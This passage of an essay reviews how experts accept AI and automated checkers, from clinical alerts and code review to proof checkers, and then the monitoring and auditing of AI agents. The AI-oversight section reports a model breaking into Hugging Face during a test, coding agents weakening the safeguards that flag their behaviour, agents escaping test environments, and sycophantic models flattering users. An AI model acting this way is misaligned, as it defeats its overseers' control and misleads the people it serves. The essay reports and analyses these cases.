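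Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever had a cold. The tool displayed a yellow box advising her to check his heart because his pulse was fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri likes being second-guessed in this way. She finds the advice helpful about half the time and seldom wrong, and compares it to having a superior who tells her when she could do better.

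Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied nearly 40,000 visits after Penda gave the second version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. The AI also ran unseen for the other half, so the researchers could count the alerts those clinicians would have received. They measured resistance mainly by the share of visits "left in red", in which the AI's last assessment of some part of the visit was still red.

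At first the alerts made almost no difference. Both groups left 35–40% of visits in red, although Penda's reviewers thought the alerts were generally good. Part of the problem was that the system had become slow and its advice came late, so Penda's engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Managers coached clinicians to write their notes during the visit instead of afterwards, and each clinic chose a respected colleague to promote the tool. Penda also showed clinicians how often they left visits in red and how they ranked against their peers, and the figures surprised many of them.

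The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among the others. Those who could see the alerts also began to make fewer of the mistakes that set one off, and the share of their visits that started red fell from 45% to 35%. Independent physicians, who did not know which visits had involved the AI, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the visits that had. In the first month, before the campaign, the reduction in treatment errors had been only about 4%, which could have been chance.

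OpenAI paid for the study, and its staff helped write it. A visit left in red was not necessarily a failure. The physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits left in red over treatment, but a diagnostic error in only 46% of those left in red over diagnosis. Clinicians who ignored a red alert about a diagnosis may therefore have been right about half the time. Responding to the alerts also took time, and the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes for clinicians with the AI and 13.0 for the others.

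A later randomised trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured outcomes for 9,347 patients of 103 clinical officers in 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the AI and 2.0% of those whose clinician did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public quotes Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, as saying that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

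Penda added no incentives or enforcement for this trial. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians most often followed the advice only in part, doing so in 57.3% of these cases. They followed it fully in 19.5% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinicians' response was justified in only 28.4%.

### Accepting advice that doesn't help

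High acceptance does not prove that a checker improves care. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied 21 health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Each worker examined a patient, wrote a plan and revised it after reading an AI's comments. A physician at the clinic separately examined and treated the same patient, then judged the original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

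The AI made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and the health workers followed about a third of them. The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and overwhelmingly called the comments helpful. Academic physicians who read only the written notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. The workers were barely better than chance at picking the recommendations that would bring their plans closer to the physician's.

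This weakens the Penda results a little, because the reviewers there also worked from written notes, and an AI that comments on notes may improve the notes more than the care. It also complicates the idea that a human who makes the final decision will filter out bad advice. The Nigerian workers made the final decisions, and their choices added almost nothing. They may have taken less care than usual, since no patient's treatment depended on their choices.

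### Automated review of programmers' code

Programmers have been unusually quick to adopt AI that writes code. In Stack Overflow's 2025 developer survey, 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, although more distrusted the accuracy of the output than trusted it. Programmers are also used to criticism. In most companies, a colleague must read and approve a change to the code before it takes effect, a step called code review.

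The clearest evidence about automated criticism comes from Facebook and predates today's AI. Its engineers built Infer, a program that looks for certain errors in code without running it. Dino Distefano and colleagues reported in 2019 that they first ran Infer on the company's existing code and gave programmers lists of 20 to 30 problems. The programmers fixed almost none of them. The team then had Infer comment on each new change during code review, and programmers fixed more than 70% of the problems it reported, even though the analysis and its rate of false alarms had stayed the same.

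If programmers simply disliked being corrected by a machine, they would probably have ignored reports during code review as well as those that came later. Distefano's team offered two explanations for the difference. A programmer who has moved on to other work must spend time remembering the old code, and a report of an old problem may reach someone who did not write that code. Social pressure could be a third explanation, because the colleague waiting to approve a change during review can also see the comment.

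Google's engineers set a strict limit on false alarms from automated code checks. They counted a warning as an *effective false positive* if the programmer took no useful action after seeing it, even if the warning was technically correct. A check risked being switched off if more than about 10% of its warnings were effective false positives. Doctors, by contrast, may dismiss the same drug warning for years before anyone removes it.

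Reviewers based on large language models can comment on almost anything, which makes false alarms harder to control. Atlassian, an Australian software company, reported in January 2026 on a year of using one. Programmers changed their code after 38.7% of its comments, compared with about 44% of comments from human colleagues. At Beko, a Turkish appliance maker, programmers marked 73.8% of an AI reviewer's comments as resolved, but the average time to finish a change rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. Beko's percentage is not comparable with Atlassian's, since marking a comment as resolved is easier than changing the code.

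Google reported in 2024 that its programmers accepted 37% of the code its AI offered to complete for them, close to Atlassian's 38.7% for review comments. The comparison is rough because the companies differ, and because rejecting a suggested line of code takes no effort, whereas a review comment stays on the page until someone deals with it. Still, if programmers resented AI criticism much more than AI help, a larger gap would be likely.

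Programmers also seem more likely to act on an AI review if they asked for it. In 2025 Kexin Sun and colleagues examined more than 22,000 AI review comments in public projects on GitHub. Comments were more likely to lead to changes when they were short, included code and came from a review that somebody had requested. People who request a review may be more willing to act on it, so this doesn't show that making reviews optional would get more errors fixed.

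### Statcheck and AI review of scientific papers

Psychologists reacted much more angrily to statcheck, a program that looks for inconsistent statistics in published papers. Michèle Nuijten, Sacha Epskamp and colleagues in the Netherlands developed it. Psychology papers usually report a test statistic, the degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size) and a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect. The first two determine the p-value, so a program can recalculate it.

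Suppose a paper reports *t* = 1.90 with 28 degrees of freedom and *p* = 0.034. The usual two-sided test gives 0.068, which is above the conventional limit of 0.05, so the finding would no longer count as significant. Statcheck would flag this as a serious inconsistency. But if the researchers had planned a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in only one direction, 0.034 would be correct, and Statcheck would raise a false alarm unless it found a mention of the one-sided test in the paper.

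About half of the psychology papers that Nuijten's team could check contained at least one inconsistency, and about one in eight contained an inconsistency that might change a conclusion. In August 2016 their colleague Chris Hartgerink posted reports from the program, statcheck, on more than 50,000 papers on PubPeer, a website for public comments on research. Many authors learned from an automatic email that statcheck had examined their work, even when it had found nothing wrong. The German Psychological Society complained about false alarms and the damage to researchers' reputations, but other psychologists welcomed the reports.

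Statcheck caused much less trouble once journals used it before publication. *Psychological Science* and the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* made it part of their review process at about the same time. Nuijten and Jelte Wicherts later compared them with two similar journals, using more than 7,000 articles, and found that inconsistencies fell steeply after the journals adopted statcheck. This is better evidence that the check works than that authors like it, because authors who want to publish have little choice about correcting an error that the editor points out. But they can correct it, or explain a false alarm, before any reader sees the paper.

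In 2025 a project called YesNoError used large language models to look for errors in tens of thousands of papers and listed many of the results on its website before anyone had checked them. Nick Brown, a research-integrity specialist, looked at 40 of the flagged papers and found 14 false alarms. In one type of mistake, the AI reported that a figure was missing when it was there.

In a large experiment the same year, ICLR, a major machine learning conference, had an AI comment privately on more than 20,000 randomly chosen peer reviews. It told reviewers if a criticism was vague, for example, or if the paper already answered their question. The comments questioned experts' judgement of other experts' work, but only the reviewer and the conference's organisers could see them, and reviewers were free to ignore them. Nitya Thakkar and colleagues reported that 27% of the reviewers who received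 comments revised their reviews.

Scientists use AI more readily to do their work. In a 2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, 62% of researchers used it for research or publishing tasks, up from 45% a year earlier. Wiley's figure counts people who have used any such tool, while ICLR's 27% counts people who acted on one particular set of comments, so comparing the two would be misleading. Researchers also seem to like AI criticism they have asked for. In a study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, 57% of 308 researchers found an AI's comments on their own papers helpful or very helpful.

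### Conditions that recur where experts accepted checking

| AI or automated checker | When the objection arrives | Share that experts acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Infer, lists of old problems | Long after the programmer wrote the code | Almost none |
| Infer, comments during code review | Before the change takes effect | Over 70% |
| Vara's alerts in Germany | Just after the radiologist calls a scan clear | 48% |
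| Penda's red alerts, randomised trial | During the visit | 19.5% fully, 57.3% partly |
| AI comments in Nigeria | After the health worker drafts a plan | About a third |
| Atlassian's AI reviewer | Before the change takes effect | 38.7% |
| ICLR's comments on peer reviews | Shortly after the reviewer submits | 27% of reviewers revised |

The evidence is strongest for timing, because Facebook changed little else. Penda's designers also found in testing that timing mattered. At first, the AI commented when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan, and it was embarrassing to take it back.

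This helps explain Fogliato's experiment, in which veterinary radiologists were less receptive to AI after recording their own reading. The German radiologists had also committed to a reading, but still accepted nearly half the objections. A useful time to object may be after experts have formed their own view but before changing it means extra work or an awkward explanation.

Fewer false alarms also help, and designers can reduce them partly by keeping the software silent when it agrees with the expert. Vara's software stayed silent in over 40% of the cases it rated highly suspicious, because the radiologist had already noticed something. Penda had to relax its standards for patient histories because the AI was raising red alerts over details that its clinicians did not normally record. Such settings may need adjusting in each new place. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation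 of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography AI needed a new threshold when British researchers tried it at working clinics. But Penda's first month showed that accuracy isn't enough by itself.

The evidence on privacy is mixed. The German software showed its results to the second radiologist only if that person was also using it, ICLR did not show its comments to authors, and the worst reaction to statcheck followed public posting. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) warns that senior surgical staff may dislike AI that continuously records and evaluates them, though this is opinion, not data.

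Penda's managers could see which clinicians ignored the alerts, and acceptance rose after they began telling clinicians their scores. Senior doctors might react differently, because these clinicians were employees with less training than physicians, and their scores came with coaching from colleagues. The campaign failed with the clinicians who ignored the most alerts, whose rate got worse again towards the end. Clinicians who know a manager is counting may also follow advice they privately doubt, so a fall in visits left in red is weaker evidence that they trusted the AI.

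Experts kept the final decision in nearly all of these cases, including the ones where they ignored the tool. Facebook's programmers were as free to reject a comment during code review as to ignore a list. Control over the decision therefore can't explain why acceptance varied so much, though experts might have refused some of these tools altogether without that control. Statcheck comes closest to an exception, because an editor can hold back a paper until its author deals with the error. In that case, the objection usually has a correct answer that both editor and author can work out.

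## What the record predicts for tools that oversee AI systems

An *AI oversight tool* reviews the behaviour or output of an AI system, and may be software or a procedure that people carry out. Experts may resist such a tool even though it checks a machine, because a person usually has to act on what it finds, and the findings may also reflect on that person's judgement.

### Whose judgement the tool checks

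Suppose a mathematician runs an AI's 200-page proof through a program that checks every step. If the program finds a gap, the mistake is the AI's. Now suppose a team at an AI company is training a new model, and a monitor flags the model's behaviour as dangerous. The monitor reviews the AI, but responding to the flag may mean stopping a run that the team chose to start, under safeguards they thought sufficient. An outside auditor who asks whether the company tested the model properly is reviewing the team's judgement directly.

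The record so far suggests that experts will fairly readily accept tools that check an AI's output, because such tools do not threaten anyone's self-image or freedom to decide. Overconfidence should also matter less, since people in Logg's experiments were much more willing to choose an algorithm over a stranger's estimate than over their own.

AI developers, by contrast, will probably resist checks on their own decisions about training, testing and release, except where they can easily disagree with the check, where its alarms are usually right, or where the law or customers require it. Accurate alarms and easy corrections helped AI checkers succeed with doctors and programmers, and Porter's argument about distrust from outside explains why requirements matter.

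A tool that checks an AI's work can also become a check on the expert who uses it. A programmer who approves an AI's code and puts it into use has vouched for it, so a tool that later finds a bug is checking the programmer's judgement too. Experts are therefore likely to be most willing to have AI output checked before they vouch for it.

### Proof checkers in mathematics

A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps by fixed rules. Someone must first *formalise* the proof, which means rewriting it in a language the program can read. Mathematicians writing for each other leave out most of the steps. They might call it obvious that the sum of two even numbers is even. A formal version would write the numbers as 2*m* and 2*n*, state that 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*), and name the rule that allows the rearrangement. Lean, a popular checker, passes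 every proof through a small core program, so a reader has to trust that core but not the author.

A computer proof checker tests the judgement of the mathematician who wrote the proof, and for decades hardly any mathematicians used one. Nicolaas de Bruijn began work on an early system, Automath, in the Netherlands in 1967. Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, recalled in 2014 that computer checking had been almost a forbidden subject among mathematicians when he became interested in it. He had good reason to be interested, because in 1998 another mathematician had argued that a theorem in one of his papers was false, and Voevodsky went on believing the theorem until 2013, when he realised it was wrong.

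However, practical reasons are enough to explain the slow uptake of proof checkers, without invoking pride. Freek Wiedijk, a Dutch computer scientist, estimated in 2008 that formalising a single page of an undergraduate textbook took about a week. A checker also rejects a correct proof if a step is missing, so mathematicians see many of its rejections as false alarms. Journals did not ask for formal proofs, and a mathematician could expect little credit for spending a year confirming a result that colleagues already believed.

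Some mathematicians did have their own work checked, mostly when colleagues could not check it. Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, depended on long computer calculations. After several years, the referees reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not certify all of it. Hales organised a formal proof, which took from 2003 to 2014. In December 2020 the Fields Medallist Peter Scholze publicly asked for help formalising one of his own theorems because he had some doubts about its proof, and volunteers finished in July 2022. Like the cardiologists who measured blood pressure inside an artery, these mathematicians welcomed a second opinion when they were unsure.

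AI has since produced proofs faster than people can read them. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 21 September 2026, describes a model that the company had begun training on 28 August. The model had already solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow, and more than 100 other long-standing problems. Two weeks later, according to *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company released a large set of results with formal versions in Lean.

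Formalising a proof also became much quicker. Hales's formal proof had taken 11 years. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, from October 2026, announced an AI proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. The AI found it on 18 October, and a Lean version existed the next day.

A dispute about OpenAI's releases suggests that people now take these checks seriously. The company had delayed one release until the Lean version was complete. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of a social network for mathematicians, quotes the independent advisory group that OpenAI had been consulting as saying there was "no scientific reason" for further delay, since the Lean version was now complete by OpenAI's own account. The two sides disagreed about access, not about whether a computer's check counts. But the group was reasoning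 from OpenAI's own standard, so its members might not accept a Lean proof as conclusive.

A proof checker also leaves mathematicians much to judge. It cannot check whether the formal statement matches the original problem, so someone who understands the problem has to read the definitions. It does not ensure that a paper credits earlier work or is well explained. OpenAI called its manuscripts "raw research data", asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them, and promised to improve the citations and exposition in future releases.

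This history fits the prediction, since mathematicians mostly ignored proof checkers for their own work and now rely on them for an AI's. But formalising a proof became easier over the same period, and that may explain the whole change. Late in 2023, before AI could do much of the work, Terence Tao and a group of volunteers formalised a new theorem by Tao and three colleagues in about three weeks, apparently with enthusiasm. If mathematicians now run their own papers through the software before publishing, then effort was the main obstacle. If they check only the AI's proofs, even when checking their own takes almost no effort, then they probably do mind being checked.

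### AI agents and monitors at OpenAI

AI researchers have quickly adopted AI agents, which write code, run experiments and fix faults with little supervision. OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that nearly everyone at the company used agents. In June 2026 the median researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output as in November 2025. By mid-August the research staff were running 3.1 working days of agent time for every day a person worked, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

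EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main figures from OpenAI's November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). In October the median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day at list prices, and agents completed, without any human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the agents.

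The agents mostly do work that people have already decided on. In September OpenAI reported that people still set research priorities and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a tiny share of the agents' output. The hypothesis about second-guessing predicts this division of labour, but the measure exaggerates it because OpenAI counted output by length, and a plan is much shorter than the code that carries it out.

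Monitoring of the agents grew more slowly at first. In March 2026, OpenAI was using an AI model to read through an agent's work after the session ended and pass suspicious cases to people (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). In July, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and tightened its monitoring.

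*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring examines every token (roughly, a word or part of a word) that a model processes, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It uses about 20% more computing power, and OpenAI made it compulsory for a major type of training on its more capable models. By late October, the company had several layers of automated review, and people responded to what it found, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The monitoring has had gaps. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI also reported in October that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

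Strict monitoring came after the agents, which is what resistance would produce, but late adoption has other causes. There was little to monitor until the agents were capable and widely used. Monitoring takes computing power that researchers want for experiments, and its benefit is hard to see until something goes wrong. In the case that mattered most, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. This is a mistake about risk, like a surgeon skipping the checklist because the operation looks routine, and it can happen without anyone resenting the monitor.

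A new restriction was also fairly easy to obey. On 7 August OpenAI limited its newest model, Astra, to more secure research environments because of its possible hacking ability. Over the following week, in the training work OpenAI analysed, Astra-class models' use of computing power fell by 59.2%. Other models' use rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of that drop. By these figures, Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and the total fell by only about 2%. Researchers who can switch to another model have less reason to fight a restriction than those who have to stop work, so a limit on every model at once would be a harder test.

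The survey question about what researchers would sacrifice is close to the price test that could compare advice with manual help. Completing the comparison would require asking the same researchers what they would give up to keep the monitors. The 20% of extra computing power doesn't show this, because managers imposed it and it applies only to the work that OpenAI monitors. It would also be useful to have records, like those hospitals have collected for decades, of how many alerts the staff dismissed and how many of those dismissals outside reviewers thought justified.

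### Developers who want oversight

AI developers are only partly like surgeons facing an unwanted checklist, because many of them think their own product could be dangerous, and some joined the field for that reason. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to impose mandatory safety rules. Someone who mainly wanted to avoid scrutiny would be unlikely to ask for that.

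Developers have also built a good deal of oversight without being told to:

- Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, urged AI companies to consider whether their design choices would make it harder to monitor the reasoning that models write out before answering. A researcher at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, was among the endorsers.
- In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results.
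- Anthropic has released tools for auditing AI models, including Petri and Bloom, that other researchers can use and modify, as besthub.dev's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Monitor Frontier AI Agent Behavior* describes.
- OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, commits the company to publishing cases of models behaving in unintended ways, and it came with six of them.
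- OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) explains the company's own tests and where they fall short.

EconoTimes reports that contributions to safety and alignment at OpenAI rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any research area the company tracked. OpenAI linked this to new hires, staff changing jobs and the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident. Checking is also a prized skill in AI research, and finding a dangerous flaw in a model can build a researcher's reputation. A nurse who finds that a surgeon has skipped a step seldom gets that kind of recognition.

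This is good evidence against the idea that AI developers dislike oversight in general. It is weaker evidence that they accept checks on their own decisions, because a company that builds its own monitor also decides what counts as an alarm and what to do about one. Freidson would have expected developers to accept rules they made themselves. Developers' calls for binding rules are stronger evidence, since a law would apply whether or not the company agreed with it in a particular case. But these calls can also have a commercial motive, because a company that already spends a fifth more on monitoring would like its rivals to do the same.

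### Outside evaluators and auditors

AI developers already invite outside organisations to test some models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, a private one. Invited evaluators can embarrass a developer but can't normally stop a release, so the developer still makes the final decision, as doctors do with most decision-support tools.

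Developers have been less welcoming when a law would take away some of that control. In 2024 the California legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. The bill would also have made developers liable for certain disasters and required them to be able to shut a model down, so their opposition is weak evidence of how they view audits in particular. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter supporting the bill, so in this case at least, many of the experts wanted a check that their employers opposed.

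In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues describe in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York already required large developers to report on safety, and Illinois added an annual audit by an independent third party. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

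A large developer would find it hard to avoid these laws by moving its business elsewhere, because lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Surgeons at private hospitals could avoid the checklist more easily. EconoTimes reports that in November 2026 California also sued OpenAI, asking a court to order safeguards after at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped from test environments. Such pressure should lead to more formal checking, however developers feel about it, but it could also produce the hollow compliance that surgical checklists met in Ontario.

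The Illinois law leaves developers to hire their own auditors, and an experiment in India shows why that might matter. Factories in the state of Gujarat had to have a pollution audit every year, but each factory chose and paid its auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 that these auditors regularly recorded pollution as just below the legal limit when it was above. For a randomly chosen half of 473 factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because several things changed together, the experiment cannot show how much the payment alone mattered, but it does show that auditors can become lenient when the companies they audit can replace them.

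### Checkers that flatter their users

Software sellers face the same temptation if users reward AI that agrees with them. Training can encourage an AI to tell people what they want to hear, which researchers call *sycophancy*. Developers often train a model on ratings of its answers, given by people or by another model that predicts which answers people prefer. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2023 that both kinds of rater sometimes rated a well-written answer that agreed with the user's mistake above a correct one.

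In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days of release because it had made the model too flattering. The company explained that it had begun to use people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which had probably weakened its other safeguards against flattery. Before the release, some of its expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off. OpenAI overrode this check on its own judgement because users who tried the update had liked it, and later called that the wrong decision.

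In a 2025 paper, Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 AI models and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or harming somebody. They then had about 800 people discuss a real conflict of their own with an AI that was either flattering or not. Those who talked to the flattering AI became more certain that they had been right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again.

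Steve Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments with more than 3,000 people, mostly about political questions such as gun control. Talking to an AI that agreed with them made people's views more extreme and more certain. People preferred this AI to one that disagreed, and they thought it was unbiased while the disagreeable one was heavily biased. A checker may therefore seem less accurate to its users simply because it contradicts them. The same follows arithmetically for a psychologist who overestimates their own accuracy, since they will blame a good tool for too many of their disagreements with it.

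None of these participants were experts whose own work was under review, and people can't look up the answer to a dispute with a friend. Flattery may backfire when people can check the facts. In a small experiment by María Victoria Carro, people answered factual questions with the help of an AI, and those whose AI endorsed their wrong answers came to trust it less.

Ivo Petrov and colleagues altered recent competition problems so that the statement to be proved was false, then asked AI models for a proof. GPT-5, the best of the models they tested in 2025, accepted the false statement 29% of the time instead of pointing out the error. Newer models are far better at mathematics, but a language model that reviews proofs can still be biased towards pleasing its users. The proof checker Lean has no such bias, because it applies the same rules to every proof and isn't trained on its users' approval.

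Most professional work has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean, so buyers often judge a checker by how many of its comments people accept. That measure can mislead them even if nobody intends to flatter anyone. Suppose an AI reviewer makes 50 minor comments on doctors' plans and 50 objections to the main diagnosis, and the doctors accept 35 of the comments and 10 of the objections. The acceptance rate is 45%. If the seller removes every objection to a diagnosis, the rate rises to 70%. But if half of those objections were correct, the doctors have lost 25 good warnings, including some they would have acted on.

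The strength of this pressure depends on who chooses the product. An individual doctor who pays for an AI checker can cancel it after an irritating week, but a hospital that pays for avoidable injuries has a reason to prefer a checker that is sometimes unwelcome. Even a hospital may rely on its staff's opinions, though, and these can mislead it. The health workers in Nigeria overwhelmingly praised comments that did little for their patients.

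A checker might still be pleasant to use without being too agreeable. Rathje and colleagues found that people enjoyed a flattering AI mainly because it validated them, while their views became more extreme mainly because it gave them one-sided facts. A checker could therefore acknowledge what a doctor has done well and still report a finding that doesn't fit the diagnosis.
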